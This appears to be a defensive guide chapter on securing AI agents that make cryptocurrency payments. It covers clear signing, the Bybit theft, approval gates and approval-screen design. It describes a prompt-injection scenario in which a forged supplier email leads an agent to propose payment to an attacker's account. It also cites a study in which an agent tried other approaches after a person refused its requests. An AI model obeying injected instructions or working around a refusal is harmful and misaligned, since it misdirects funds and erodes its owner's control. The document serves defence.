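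An earlier standard, EIP-712, lets an application present a message for signing as labelled fields. Trail of Bits' *Implement EIP-7730 today* (2025) calls it a step forward, but not enough. According to *ERC-7730* by Castillo, Rein and colleagues (2024), the type of an EIP-712 field may show that it contains an integer, but not whether that integer is an amount, a percentage or a date.

ERC-7730 adds a descriptor, a file that tells wallets how to display a contract's functions. For the Northwind payment, a wallet would use it as follows:

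1. The wallet checks that the descriptor applies to this contract on this blockchain.
2. It matches the four-byte code to a function, here a token transfer.
3. It extracts the recipient and the amount.
4. It converts the amount using the token's decimal places and symbol.
5. It replaces the recipient's address with a name if it has a trusted source for one.

The screen can then read "Send 4,800 USDC to Northwind". According to *Clear Signing* (Bruikman, 2026), which announced the system's launch on 12 May, anyone can write a descriptor, independent reviewers vouch for its accuracy, and each wallet decides which reviewers to trust. The specification was still a draft in November 2026.

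How much the owner learns depends on the transaction:

| Transaction | What the wallet can show | What the owner still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Token transfer | The token, the amount and the recipient | Whether the recipient is really the supplier |
| Permission to withdraw tokens | The address that gets permission, and the amount or "Unlimited" | What that address will do with the permission |
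| Swap | The amount paid and the minimum to receive | Whether the minimum is a fair price |
| A call inside another call | The inner call if it has a descriptor, otherwise perhaps only a hash | What a call shown as a hash will do |
| A function without a descriptor | "Unknown function" and the raw values | What the function is for |

Wide coverage will take time. Sourcify's *Introduction to ERC-7730* notes the difficulty of extending the system to millions of contracts and dozens of wallets.

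A readable screen can also show false information. Castillo and colleagues warn about misleading descriptors and copied token symbols. An attacker might put "to Northwind" in a token's name, so that the screen appears to name the recipient before it shows the real address. They recommend that wallets show full addresses beside names and warn users about anything the wallet can't verify.

Clear signing describes what the owner asks the blockchain to do, which may differ from what happens. The Ethereum Foundation (2026) is therefore also exploring transaction assertions, which would enforce a transaction's final outcome, much like the post-conditions in smart-contract wallets.

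### The Bybit theft

In February 2025, several people at the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit approved a transaction that did something different from what they were shown. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) dates the resulting theft to about 21 February and attributes it to North Korea.

The money stolen from Bybit was in a wallet that needed approval from at least three people, according to NCC Group's *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*. Bybit managed the wallet through a website run by a company called Safe. Safe and the security firm Mandiant found that the attackers had compromised a Safe developer's laptop and used it to get into Safe's cloud account, according to The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025). Hacken's *Bybit Hack* reports that the attackers planted code in the website's files two days before the theft.

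Bybit's staff then tried to move funds from an offline "cold" wallet to a "warm" one, according to an interim investigation by the security firm Sygnia, reported in The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine*. The website showed the signers the transfer they expected, but the data they signed contained a delegatecall, an instruction that makes a wallet run another contract's code with the wallet's own powers. This gave the attackers control of the wallet, and they emptied it.

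Sygnia found that the malicious code disappeared from Safe's files two minutes after the theft (Sikder, 2025, *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds*). DL News reports that another firm, Verichains, independently reached the same conclusions.

In the Bybit theft, requiring three approvals didn't help much because all the signers relied on the same false display. They also had a hardware device but didn't verify the full details on it, according to *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* in Communications of the ACM. Clear signing on that device might have exposed the mismatch. But if the device had no descriptor for the attackers' contract, it might have shown only a hash or a warning, and the signers would have had to treat that as a reason to stop.

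The theft involved no AI agent, and the Northwind attacker cannot break into a supplier of wallet software. But an agent that writes its own confirmation can produce the same mismatch after reading one forged email.

### Which payments should go to a person?

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes an approval gate that checks each action against a list of forbidden actions, then against a list of permitted ones, and sends everything else to a person. Designers sort actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone could undo them. Stablecoin payments are all hard to undo, so the company has to sort them by size and by how well its own records support them:

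| The agent proposes | Decision |
|---|---|
| $4,800 to Northwind's registered account, with the amount taken from the employee's request | Pay |
| A payment to a supplier that isn't in the register | Ask a person |
| $4,800 to an account that differs from the registered one | Ask a person |
| $12,000 to Northwind, whose cap is $10,000 | Ask a person |
| A payment whose amount comes only from the invoice | Ask a person, unless the amount matches a purchase order |
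| Unlimited permission for an unknown address to withdraw tokens | Refuse |

Ordinary software has to apply these rules, because an injection could make the agent treat the attacker's account as routine.

A refusal also needs to last. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide what to let agents do, one interviewee refused several requests and the agent tried another approach. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the agent still respected the limit. If the owner rejects a payment to an account, the guard should block all payments to that account, whatever the tool or amount, until the owner changes the decision.

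### The cost of asking

If the company makes 200 payments a month and its rules refer 5 per cent of them to the owner, reviewing those 10 at three minutes each takes half an hour. Reviewing all 200 would take ten hours. If the rules refer a forged payment, the owner would also see it as one of 10 instead of one of 200.

Frequent prompts appear to reduce attention, though the evidence here comes from reviewing code, which isn't the same as approving payments. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that as reviewers approved more code written by AI agents, they made 28 per cent fewer comments. Some of that decline could be justified trust in code that had proved reliable, but the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. The paper describes this pattern as more consistent with habit than with trust alone.

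The content of approval prompts matters too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that weak user review was a factor in 105. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a short setup script looks harmless, but approving it lets the script run any code it contains.

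### Doesn't approval defeat the purpose of an agent?

A company that uses an agent to save time may object to any system that makes someone check the agent's work, because an owner who has to compare every invoice with the records might as well make the payments themselves.

A person can approve a payee or a rule once instead of approving each payment separately. European law allows this for bank payments. Under Article 13 of the Commission's regulation, a provider must authenticate customers when they create or change a list of trusted payees, but may skip this step for later payments to anyone on the list. Article 14 allows one approval for a series of payments of the same amount to the same payee. For Northwind, one approval could replace 12 monthly ones.

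That one approval needs more care than any of the 12 would have. If the owner adds the attacker's account to the register, that account could receive $57,600 in a year from monthly payments of $4,800, though Northwind would probably complain about its unpaid invoices long before then.

The rule also has to be narrow. An "always allow" button may cover far more than the user had in mind, and *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* warns that such choices quietly widen what the agent may do. "Pay Northwind's registered account up to $5,000 a month until June" is much safer than "allow payments". Software also shouldn't create a permanent rule just because the owner has approved ten similar payments in a row. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to get the work done.

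The survey also describes software that estimates the risk of each action and asks a person to approve only the riskier ones. It is the only approach claimed to offer both high security and few interruptions, but the survey found no product using it. Checks on the payee and the amount are cruder, but a company can already use them.

### What the owner sees when Northwind's account changes

Suppose the agent proposes to send the December payment to the account in November's forged email. The guard finds a different account in the register, holds the payment and sends this to the owner's approval app:

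| Item | What the owner sees | Where the information comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | 4,800 USDC | The transaction |
| Recipient | The full address, marked "not in the register" | The transaction and the register |
| Supplier requested | Northwind | The employee's request |
| Registered account | A different full address, last paid in November | The register and the payment records |
| Source of the new account | An email from outside the company | The provenance label |
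| Reason for asking | The account has changed | The guard's rules |

The screen should show both addresses in full, because attackers can create an address that begins and ends with the same characters as a real one. It should also leave out the phrase "Pay Northwind". The employee did ask to pay Northwind, but the phrase would put a familiar name beside an account that only the forged email links to the supplier.

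The owner needs to call Northwind on a number the company had before the email arrived and ask whether the supplier has changed its account. Studying the screen more closely can't answer that question, and replying to the email or calling the number in it could put the owner in touch with the attacker.

The approval app should let the owner hold the payment, reject it or send it to the registered account, but not approve the new account. If Northwind confirms the change, the owner has to update the register before paying the new account. This takes longer than pressing "approve", but it stops an owner rushing through ten requests from adding an attacker's account with one tap.
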